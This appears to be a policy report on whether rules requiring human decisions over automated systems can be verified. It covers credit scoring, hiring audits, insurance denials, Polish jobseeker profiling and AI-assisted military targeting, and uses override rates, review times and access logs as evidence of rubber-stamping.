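Applicants have had more success in obtaining explanations than in stopping automated scores. In an Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit poorly. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* adds that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied but can withhold the algorithm from the customer. If the agency claims a trade secret, an authority or court can see the information and weigh both sides' interests. An inspector may therefore be able to check information that is withheld from the applicant.

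In late 2025 the Wiesbaden court applied this standard to OQ's case. SCHUFA must tell her which of her data it used, rank them by their influence on her score, and explain how changes to them would have altered the score. It does not have to publish its formulas. The court ordered Hesse's data protection commissioner to act against SCHUFA but, as IHK Saarland notes, let the commissioner decide how. By then, more than seven years had passed since TeamBank refused OQ a loan. That refusal also appears to meet the condition that the Federal Court of Justice has since set for a detailed explanation.

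The Bayreuth court required a more exact explanation. For each item of data, the agency had to state what the claimant's score would have been without it. An inspector can check this by removing the item and recalculating the score. If the agency says that an applicant's frequent moves lowered the score from 91 to 86 per cent, the new calculation should give 91. A general statement that moving house can affect creditworthiness cannot be tested this way. But even an exact explanation covers only the score, and does not show how heavily the bank relied on that score.

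On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a fine of €492,000 on a financial company for failing in its duty to explain automated rejections of credit card applications. When applicants asked why they had been rejected, the company replied with standard phrases, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. Some of them had good credit scores, Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2892* reports. The fine shows that a regulator can punish a lender for failing to explain openly automated decisions. It is little evidence that a regulator could catch Novak, because no officer took part in the Hamburg decisions and the commissioner did not have to uncover rubber-stamping.

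An automated rating by the Austrian credit agency KSV1870 prevented a customer from getting an energy contract. The decision on the customer's complaint by the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, names both the agency and the energy supplier as respondents. noyb (2025), the campaign group that represented the customer, reports that the authority found the rating unlawful, prohibited KSV1870 from carrying out such checks on the customer without consent, and reprimanded both companies for their lack of transparency. Joint proceedings help verification because the agency can explain the score and the supplier can explain how it used it. In the German lawsuits against credit agencies, the lenders were not defendants, so judges had to infer their conduct.

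### The new score and the new German law

SCHUFA began introducing a simpler score in spring 2026. It replaces more than 250 possible factors with twelve criteria, each worth a published number of points, so people can add up their own scores. PwC Legal reports that SCHUFA has also launched a free digital account where people can see their data and score, and that it now keeps negative data for less time. Critics in the Bundestag (2026), Germany's parliament, argued in a written question that the new model still left people dependent on assessments that are hard to follow.

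A public points system makes calculation errors easy to find. It could also help outsiders study lenders. A consumer group could collect scores and loan results from volunteers and look for a sudden rise in refusals below a particular score, without the bank's help. The volunteers would not be typical applicants, so a regulator should repeat the test on the bank's full records before acting. A lender that used its own scorecard, as TeamBank did in OQ's case, would be harder to study this way.

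Since 20 November 2026, Germany has also had a new provision on scoring, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act. The GDPR lets national law authorise automated decisions, but the Court of Justice ruled in OQ's case that such a law must include safeguards, including the rights to have a person intervene and to challenge the result. Bitkom (2026), a digital industry association, commented on a draft of the provision in February. It welcomed the attempt to create legal certainty after the SCHUFA ruling but argued that the draft failed to do so. It also objected to a complete ban on using address data.

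A ban on address data is much easier to verify than a ban on machine decisions, because an inspector does not have to judge how much a bank relied on the score. The inspector can look at the inputs, change an applicant's address and see whether the score moves. An agency might get around the ban by using data that closely track where people live, but the inspector could test for that too by comparing scores across neighbourhoods.

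### Reasons under American law

American federal credit law does not generally ban automated refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and its rulebook, Regulation B, governs how lenders process applications and communicate refusals and other adverse actions, as PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* explains. A lender that refuses a consumer's application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days, and must either state the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can request them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the lender's qualifying score is not specific enough. These duties are the same whether software refused the loan on its own, an employee read the file before signing off, or an employee signed off without reading it.

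The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for the rule, said in 2022 guidance that a lender could not excuse vague reasons by saying that its algorithm was too complex to explain. An agency can withdraw guidance fairly easily, but the Act itself requires lenders to give specific reasons.

In April 2026 the CFPB issued amendments to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes: the CFPB eliminated the "effects test" for discrimination, narrowed the prohibition on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these concerns the reasons a lender must give for refusing credit.

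The end of the effects test does make it harder to prove a violation from outcomes. Under that test, a regulator could challenge a lending practice that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a protected group, without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. The CFPB now says the Act does not cover such cases. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer law organisation NCLC, strongly criticises the change. Comparing refusal rates can still help to show that a lender treated people differently on purpose, but a disparity alone is no longer enough under the amended rule. German courts, by contrast, have become more willing to infer a score's role from the refusal that follows it.

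### What an inspector can learn from the reasons

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant and gives the reason in its letter as "monthly debt payments too high for your income". An inspector can reduce the debts in a copy of the application and run the bank's model again. If the model now recommends approval, the stated reason was probably real. If it still recommends refusal until the inspector also changes how long the applicant has lived at one address, the letter left out something important. This test works best when the bank has kept the exact version of the model it used.

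The check is more reliable for a machine's decision than for a person's. If Meyer refused the loan after weighing the whole file, the inspector could not rerun Meyer's judgement with lower debts, and would have to rely on Meyer's notes and on whether the reason fits the documents. And if Novak approved the model's recommendation without reading it, the software could still produce an accurate letter. A bank can therefore comply fully with the American duty, which does not require a human to decide, while leaving every decision to its model. This means that accurate refusal letters cannot verify a ban on machine decisions.

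They can help a European regulator indirectly by exposing mistakes. Banks and online retailers estimate that about 6 per cent of credit refusals are unjustified, according to institut für finanzdienstleistungen's *Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten* (2024). An applicant who reads that the bank refused the loan because of an unpaid phone bill can reply that the bill belongs to someone with the same name. If the applicant is right, and the file contained the evidence, the regulator has found a wrong recommendation that an officer confirmed. Several such cases from one desk would be a good reason to inspect it. To estimate that officer's catch rate, the regulator would also need the bank's records of wrong recommendations that the officer stopped, since those don't lead to complaints.

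## What happened to similar rules in hiring, health insurance and welfare?

New York City requires employers to audit hiring software that plays too large a part in their decisions. Several American states allow only doctors to refuse coverage on medical grounds, and Poland let job-centre clerks change a category that software had computed. Outsiders have learned something about how people in these systems behaved, but rarely through the procedures the rules provided.

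### Employers that classify their own software

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year, the employer has published a summary of the results, and candidates have received notice. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's consumer and worker protection agency, narrowed that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's judgement.

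If an employer ranks its finalists by weighting the software's score at 40 per cent, the interview at 35 per cent and experience at 25 per cent, the law covers the tool. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer covers the tool, although the software hasn't changed. A recruiter who weighs everything in her head leaves no percentages to inspect, so an outsider has only the employer's description of how she decides.

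For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

The 373 missing audits may not all be breaches. An employer might use no such tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or might be hiding an audit. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". In a companion study, some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad result could invite a discrimination lawsuit, while the city's fine is at most $1,500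 per violation per day. The published audits contain 386 ratios comparing one group's success rate with that of the most successful group, and only nine fell below the customary warning level of 0.8.

A longer search had similar results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) had found 116 audits by November 2024, covering only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Some employers and auditors had erased earlier evidence by posting new audits at the same web address as the old ones.

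The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. But all 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review covered the employers who say their recruiters make the decisions. The city could test that claim by comparing scores with outcomes, the kind of evidence the Court of Justice relied on in the SCHUFA case, but it would need the employers' records.

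Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency has that power and rarely uses it. The commissioner at the time blamed a lack of means, telling the City Council in June 2025 that her agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

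After the audit, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that it agreed to make more use of interviews and software demonstrations, but declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints or to investigate all 17 potential problems. A demonstration would show an inspector what a recruiter sees on the screen, but not how much the recruiter relies on it. The agency may do more under its current commissioner. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), it has more money and staff, a new data analysis division and an interest in algorithmic decisions.

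### Refusals reserved for doctors

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, specifies the human's role in health insurance decisions. Insurers may use software when they review claims, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. In 2025 Texas also banned automated systems from making such refusals "wholly or partly". Since July 2026 Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical refusal individually and exercise independent judgement. A log can record whether a doctor opened the patient's history, as California's rule implies they must, but not whether the doctor exercised independent judgement.

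Many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, adopted a system called PXDX more than a decade ago. The software compares each diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for it and marks mismatches for refusal. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took ten seconds. Internal documents showed over 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total.

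An inspector can rule out a real review without timings or any other record of what happened on the screen, by dividing the number of refusals by the number of people who signed them. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. This only works in extreme cases, since a company can spread the signatures over more doctors. At five minutes per claim, Cigna would have needed about 76 full-time doctors for those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

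Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews deny nobody care because they happen after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna declined to give details. Muney defended the list as a way to find claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. He may be right about many of them, but a correct refusal can still break a rule about who must decide.

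Two Cigna members sued the company in California. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reports that they accused Cigna of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In March 2025 a federal judge let parts of the case proceed.

UnitedHealth, the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans (private health plans that the US government funds for older people), faces a similar lawsuit over software called nH Predict. The software projects how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, and the plaintiffs allege that it overrode doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool only as a guide. But according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that internal documents set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days.

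For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee who had full authority to depart from the projection would have missed the target by doing so. If it applied to an average, staff had more freedom, because a longer stay for one patient could offset a shorter one for another. Either way, an inspector can learn more about the employee's real authority from such a target than from a job description.

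In February 2025 the federal court in Minnesota dismissed several claims but kept those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The surviving claims rest on the plan documents, which described clinical staff and doctors as the people who make claim decisions. The patients therefore don't need a ban on machine decisions to sue, because they can argue that the company promised that people would make those decisions.

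### Clerks who could change the category

Clerks who profiled jobseekers in Poland were allowed to correct the software. A clerk asked each unemployed person a series of questions and entered the answers in a computer. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 preset answers, according to an article for HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. The software placed 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. The profile determined what help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many jobseekers out of employment programmes and left them with no right of appeal.

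The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It found that clerks changed the computed profile in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The software may have been right most of the time. But if it had assigned one person in 20 the wrong profile, and clerks had changed only wrong profiles, they would have corrected only about 12 per cent of its mistakes. The heavy workloads and discouraging managers that the EDPS described make a rate that low plausible.

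The figure may also understate the clerks' influence. A clerk who disagreed with a profile could have chosen a different preset answer, and the software would have computed a new profile without recording an override. To detect this, an auditor would need a log of changed answers as well as changed profiles.

Poland stopped profiling jobseekers in 2019 without settling how much the clerks had decided. Its Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that the government should have set out the rules on jobseekers' data in an act of parliament instead of a ministerial regulation. That ruling required no evidence about anyone's judgement, and neither would a fine for missing logs.

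Staff at the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline, by contrast, did correct for their software's errors when a fault made it display wrong risk scores. Researchers could prove this because they could work out the correct scores, so the fault served as an unplanned seeded-error test. Any organisation that stores the inputs and the scores its staff saw could do the same analysis after a software failure, and a regulator could require it to keep those records.

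The Polish clerks met the jobseekers, much as the hotline staff heard the callers. But the profile depended on preset answers, and a clerk who noticed something those answers didn't cover needed time, and sometimes courage, to act on it.

### How the evidence came out

Complaints revealed very little. New York's agency received only two about Local Law 144 in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT firm. The city's hotline may be one reason, since only three of the Comptroller's twelve test calls reached the right agency. One test caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Even a perfect hotline would not have helped much, because rejected candidates cannot see how heavily the employer weighed a score. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, similarly tells employers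 that breaches often come to light only through structured reviews.

Cigna's patients at least knew that the company had refused to pay, but Cigna expected only 5 per cent of them to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed over a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The appeal showed that the refusal was wrong but didn't show that nobody had read his file, and he learned about PXDX from journalists.

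The chair of a congressional committee later wrote to Cigna about the system. According to ProPublica, she cited a different kind of refusal, in which the insurer declines to approve treatment in advance, and noted that about 80 per cent of certain refusals of this kind were reversed. That rate cannot be applied directly to PXDX, since people are more likely to challenge a refusal when they have a strong case.

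The Cigna leak was far more informative because it contained counts for individual doctors. But it depended on former employees who would speak only anonymously, two of them because they feared breaking confidentiality agreements. Cigna already produced the figures internally, in monthly scorecards that showed its medical directors how fast they had cleared their cases. A regulator with the power to demand documents could have asked for the same scorecards. Regulators should generally ask how managers measure their reviewers before reading a company's policy on human oversight.

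In the UnitedHealth case, evidence is emerging through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of requests, Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth must disclose records on whether it designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. This didn't depend on a regulator suspecting anything, but it took more than two years from the start of the lawsuit.

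The case may still end before anyone establishes how often clinicians departed from nH Predict's projection. In May the court set new deadlines for discovery and for deciding whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone affected. The plaintiffs argue that refusals based on nH Predict caused them to overpay for their insurance. In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence that bars claims over prices filed with a regulator, and the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposed this as more than a year late. The claim could end if the court accepts the defence or the parties settle.

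Poland's override rate was easier to get because public offices had counted the overrides and Panoptykon could ask for the figures. A private insurer or employer usually has no duty to publish them. Even in Poland, the rate showed only that clerks rarely intervened, and Panoptykon had to interview officials to find out why.

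## Can a ban on machine targeting be checked when AI proposes the targets?

People whom an army attacks on a computer's recommendation can rarely ask a court to make it hand over its records, as patients who sue an insurer can, and armies usually keep such records secret. Yet the arrangement resembles the one at the loan desk. Software proposes a target, an officer approves it, and the log records that a human decided.

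### Weapons that select and software that nominates

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It doesn't need AI, and some people count landmines as examples. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare such weapons with AI that helps people decide on attacks. This kind of AI may flag a vehicle in a video, predict where troops will move or recommend a target.

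An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it. When support software makes the same mistake, nobody is harmed unless a person accepts the output and acts on it, so that person is the safeguard. Blanchard and Bruun warn that if operators passively approve recommendations, an army is in effect using the software as an autonomous weapon.

Proposed treaties cover autonomous weapons far better than software that proposes targets. The draft text that UN negotiators discussed in 2025 described systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. A system falls outside that description if a person approves every target, however little that person checks. Existing law has a similar gap. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons. This requirement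 clearly covers autonomous weapons, but states have not settled whether it covers targeting software. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that it does when the software is built into a weapon platform or influences how forces use weapons.

A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could therefore encourage the arrangement that is hardest to verify. An army could avoid the ban by adding an approval button, much as the bank added Novak's signature.

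### Where AI enters the targeting cycle

Armies describe targeting as a cycle, which Blanchard and Bruun condense into four phases. In practice the phases overlap and repeat.

| Phase | What people do | Where AI support can enter | Role of an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aims | Commanders set the goals of a campaign | War games that shape the goals | None |
| 2. Target development | Staff identify targets, build lists and choose weapons | Nominating and ranking targets, suggesting munitions, estimating civilian harm | None |
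| 3. Execution | Forces find the targets and attack them | Tracking targets, alerting operators, comparing courses of action | Selects and attacks targets |
| 4. Assessment | Analysts judge the effects | Estimating damage, informing reports on the attack | None |

In the second phase, software might nominate a man because his movements and contacts resemble those of suspected fighters. In the third, other software might report where he is. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when someone already on a list reaches a particular place. The officer who then approves the strike may check the location carefully without rechecking whether the man is a fighter. An inspector would have to trace each target back to its first appearance on a list and find out which person or program put it there.

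The fourth phase matters for verification because damage assessments can reveal earlier mistakes. If AI also helps judge whether the dead were fighters, and uses the same data that put them on the target list, it may repeat the mistake. The army would then undercount the AI's wrong recommendations and overestimate how well its officers catch them.

In 2025 Blanchard and Bruun considered the use of AI to set a campaign's aims still more an aspiration than a reality. A year later, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, described planners asking AI what to attack and with which weapons. He added that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another's work. One officer's approval at the end doesn't replace those checks.

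### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used a system called Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, to recommend targets in Gaza. People still formally authorise the strikes, but according to Blanchard and Bruun the army reportedly set up the process to move quickly from recommendation to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the system had produced 100 targets a day in an earlier war, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. The Guardian reported that year that the military described its goal as a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. If an army reached that goal, its reviewers would never override the system, so an inspector couldn't tell from the override rate whether the software was excellent or the reviewers had stopped checking.

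Gospel mainly recommends buildings and other sites, while a system called Lavender rates people. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that, according to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the magazine reported that the main check was whether the target was a man.

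That check could catch some errors, because the system sometimes marked women by mistake. Suppose the software wrongly marks ten people on a list of 100, and one of the ten is a woman. An officer who checks only the sex of each target would reject her and wrongly approve the other nine. The log would show a human decision on every file and an override rate of 1 per cent, but the catch rate would be only 10 per cent.

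The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts disagree about what Lavender does, but they may not disagree about the directives. Israeli analysts, like the Polish job-centre clerks, could have been required to examine cases independently while their supervisors did not expect them to. The 20 seconds is also the time for one officer's step, and a commander or lawyer may have looked at the strike later.

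The most useful record would be the access log for the underlying intelligence. If analysts approved thousands of names without opening the source files, they did not examine those targets independently, unless they worked from copies elsewhere. The military holds the log, so its own investigators could read it and an Israeli court could ask for it, but a foreign court would probably need Israel's cooperation or a leak. So far the public evidence comes from anonymous insiders, as it largely did in the Cigna case, but the Cigna story was also supported by leaked counts for individual reviewers.

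### Maven and the war in Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. It grew into the Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir. The system combines data from many sources and helps staff choose targets and assign weapons to them. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that an Army unit using Maven in exercises had needed about 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell that had about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

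In the same year an operator told Bloomberg that Maven made it possible to sign off on 80 targets an hour, up from 30. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US command for the Middle East, told Bloomberg that a person checks every step that involves AI. Both statements can be true, but while 45 seconds may be enough to confirm that a photograph shows a tank, it is not enough to decide from phone records whether somebody belongs to an armed group. A minimum review time would therefore have to depend on the kind of target.

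The United States used AI on a larger scale in its 2026 war with Iran. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has been in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of the model. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon had relied heavily on AI decision support to plan strikes.

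The pace of decisions ruled out a real review at Cigna, but it is much weaker evidence here. At 30 minutes per attack, reviewing 1,000 attacks would take 500 hours, or about 63 people each working one eight-hour shift. A large headquarters can supply that many people, and they may have examined some of the targets before the war began. An outsider would need to know how many people reviewed targets, and when, to draw a conclusion from the pace.

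Early in the war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled as a military facility. NOTUS attributes the error to reportedly outdated data and says it brought scrutiny to the military's use of AI. That does not establish that AI chose the school, because people working without AI could have relied on the same outdated entry. Even an officer as careful as Meyer could have approved the strike if every document repeated the wrong label. Investigators would need to find out when someone last updated the entry, whether software nominated the site, and whether the reviewer had a recent image showing a school. If such an image was available and nobody opened it, that would be evidence of poor review.

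A defence official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command. The statement doesn't define "critical", so a nomination that shapes all later decisions might not count as critical.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Errors of this kind predate today's AI. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriot has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun use it to show that the same equipment can be a support tool or an autonomous weapon, depending on how its crew configures it.

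On 23 March 2003 a battery destroyed a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. A British military inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and their battery lacked communication links that might have given them a wider picture. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

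The crew had the power to hold fire, but most of what they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check. An approval log would have accurately shown a human decision. The inquiry learned much more by examining the crew's training, their communications and how much time they had.

On 2 April a Patriot mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the commander ordered the launchers to "ready" but did not order them to fire. The system was in auto-fire mode, so it launched by itself. This launch would have broken a rule requiring human approval for each attack, but the one that hit the Tornado would not have. The best evidence of the difference would be a record of the mode setting.

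Outsiders know these details partly because the victims were allies. Britain had a strong reason to investigate, and its inquiry could draw on American cooperation. An Iraqi family asking the same questions would have had no access to the crew or the console.

### The Pentagon's directive

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, a policy first issued in 2012 that the Pentagon can change without a vote in Congress. President Trump ordered an update by early September 2026, and what follows describes the 2023 version. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary what the update would contain, but had received no answer when NOTUS reported on it.

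The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It generally exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Software may find, rank and suggest those targets as long as the operator keeps control over the selection. A weapon that strikes the targets an officer approves from an AI-generated list can therefore avoid the senior review, even if the officer approves every target.

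If the Pentagon fielded an autonomous weapon without the required review, the missing approval would be evidence of a breach. Pentagon officials could check for the approval, and Congress has some access through annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which a 2024 law requires through 2029. A breach of the rule requiring "appropriate levels" of judgement is harder to show because that phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that even the term "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

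### The 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its version of the annual defence policy bill, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*. The bill would put the directive's review process and its phrase about human judgement into law. It would also prohibit the military from using AI to decide on a nuclear launch or to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. AI could not plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS notes that the text does not specify what such judgement involves.

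The committee's text is more specific about machines. According to the Arms Control Association, it requires human supervision, a way to stop the system, manual control if something fails, and records of the data and logic used to select targets. An engineer could test whether the stop control works, and an auditor could check whether the records exist. The records would help an investigator learn why the software proposed a school as a target, but they would not show whether the officer had considered that reasoning unless the system also recorded what the officer opened and when.

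The text would also create a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could include both the errors officers caught and those they missed, and an auditor needs both to estimate the share of errors that officers catch. But staff could only report errors they recognised, so a strike on a wrongly identified person might be recorded as a success.

The House proposal deals more directly with software that nominates targets. A May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to update its policies within a year. The updated policies would have to cover AI that helps to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including software for planning operations, developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending attacks. Officials would sort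 systems by factors such as autonomy, human involvement and the consequences of their use, and set requirements for overrides, audits and training.

As with Colorado's new law, which uses the same test, nobody would have to prove rubber-stamping before the rules apply. Using targeting software that nobody had categorised or approved could alone be a breach. The Pentagon would report to Congress twice a year through 2032 on which systems and uses it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. Members of Congress could ask about a system missing from the reports if they knew it existed. The reports would not cover how officers had handled individual targets.

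The White House opposes the provision. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) objects that it demands metrics for qualities that are "difficult to define and measure", such as the degree of "human involvement", and that bureaucracy would slow the delivery of systems that could save American lives. The objection is partly right, because a single score for human involvement could mislead as badly as an override rate. But if nobody can measure what the human contributes, Congress has little reason to rely on the Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop. The Pentagon could at least measure the time spent on each target, the information officers opened and the share of planted errors they caught in exercises.

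Neither the Senate committee's rules nor the House proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. In mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of a spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the policy bill by its Senate number. The chambers have to agree on one text, so either set of provisions could change or disappear.

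### The Geneva conference

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026, but the convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November that year without a commitment to binding rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

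Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by weapons that operate without human control. Campaigners say most countries support work towards a treaty. Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons, and campaigners accused them of blocking stronger language. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can stop an agreement.

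China has taken a position between these groups. In a 2022 paper to the talks, it supported prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them narrowly. To be banned, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once activated and meet other criteria as well. A state could therefore avoid the ban by adding a stop button, even if no one would have time to press it.

If states ban autonomous weapons, other governments may sometimes be able to detect a breach on the battlefield. A drone that keeps finding and attacking new targets while the defender jams its radio link is probably operating without a person's approval. The evidence is less clear if the drone hits only one target, because an operator may have selected that target before losing contact. Defenders can also capture drones and examine their software. But they cannot tell from the damage whether an officer who approved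 a target proposed by AI had read the file on it. They would need the attacker's records, and researchers have proposed cryptographic methods for committing to such records without publishing them.

### Testing the people who approve targets

Humanitarian law already requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Blanchard and Bruun say that the law allows people to use automated tools for parts of this work, but that there is wide agreement that humans should keep their agency in targeting decisions. An army that approved targets proposed by a machine without examining the available evidence could breach the duty to verify, even without a treaty on AI. To establish a breach, a court would need the intelligence file as it stood at the time and evidence of what the approving officer could see and had time to check.

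Military lawyers, inspectors and some congressional staff can get clearance to see classified targeting records. They could compare the access log with the approvals and check whether any targets that officers rejected were attacked anyway. Journalists and foreign governments would normally see only a summary. Publishing the catch rate and review time for a whole command might reveal less about intelligence methods than publishing individual files, but commanders could still object that an enemy could learn from these figures where their checks were weak.

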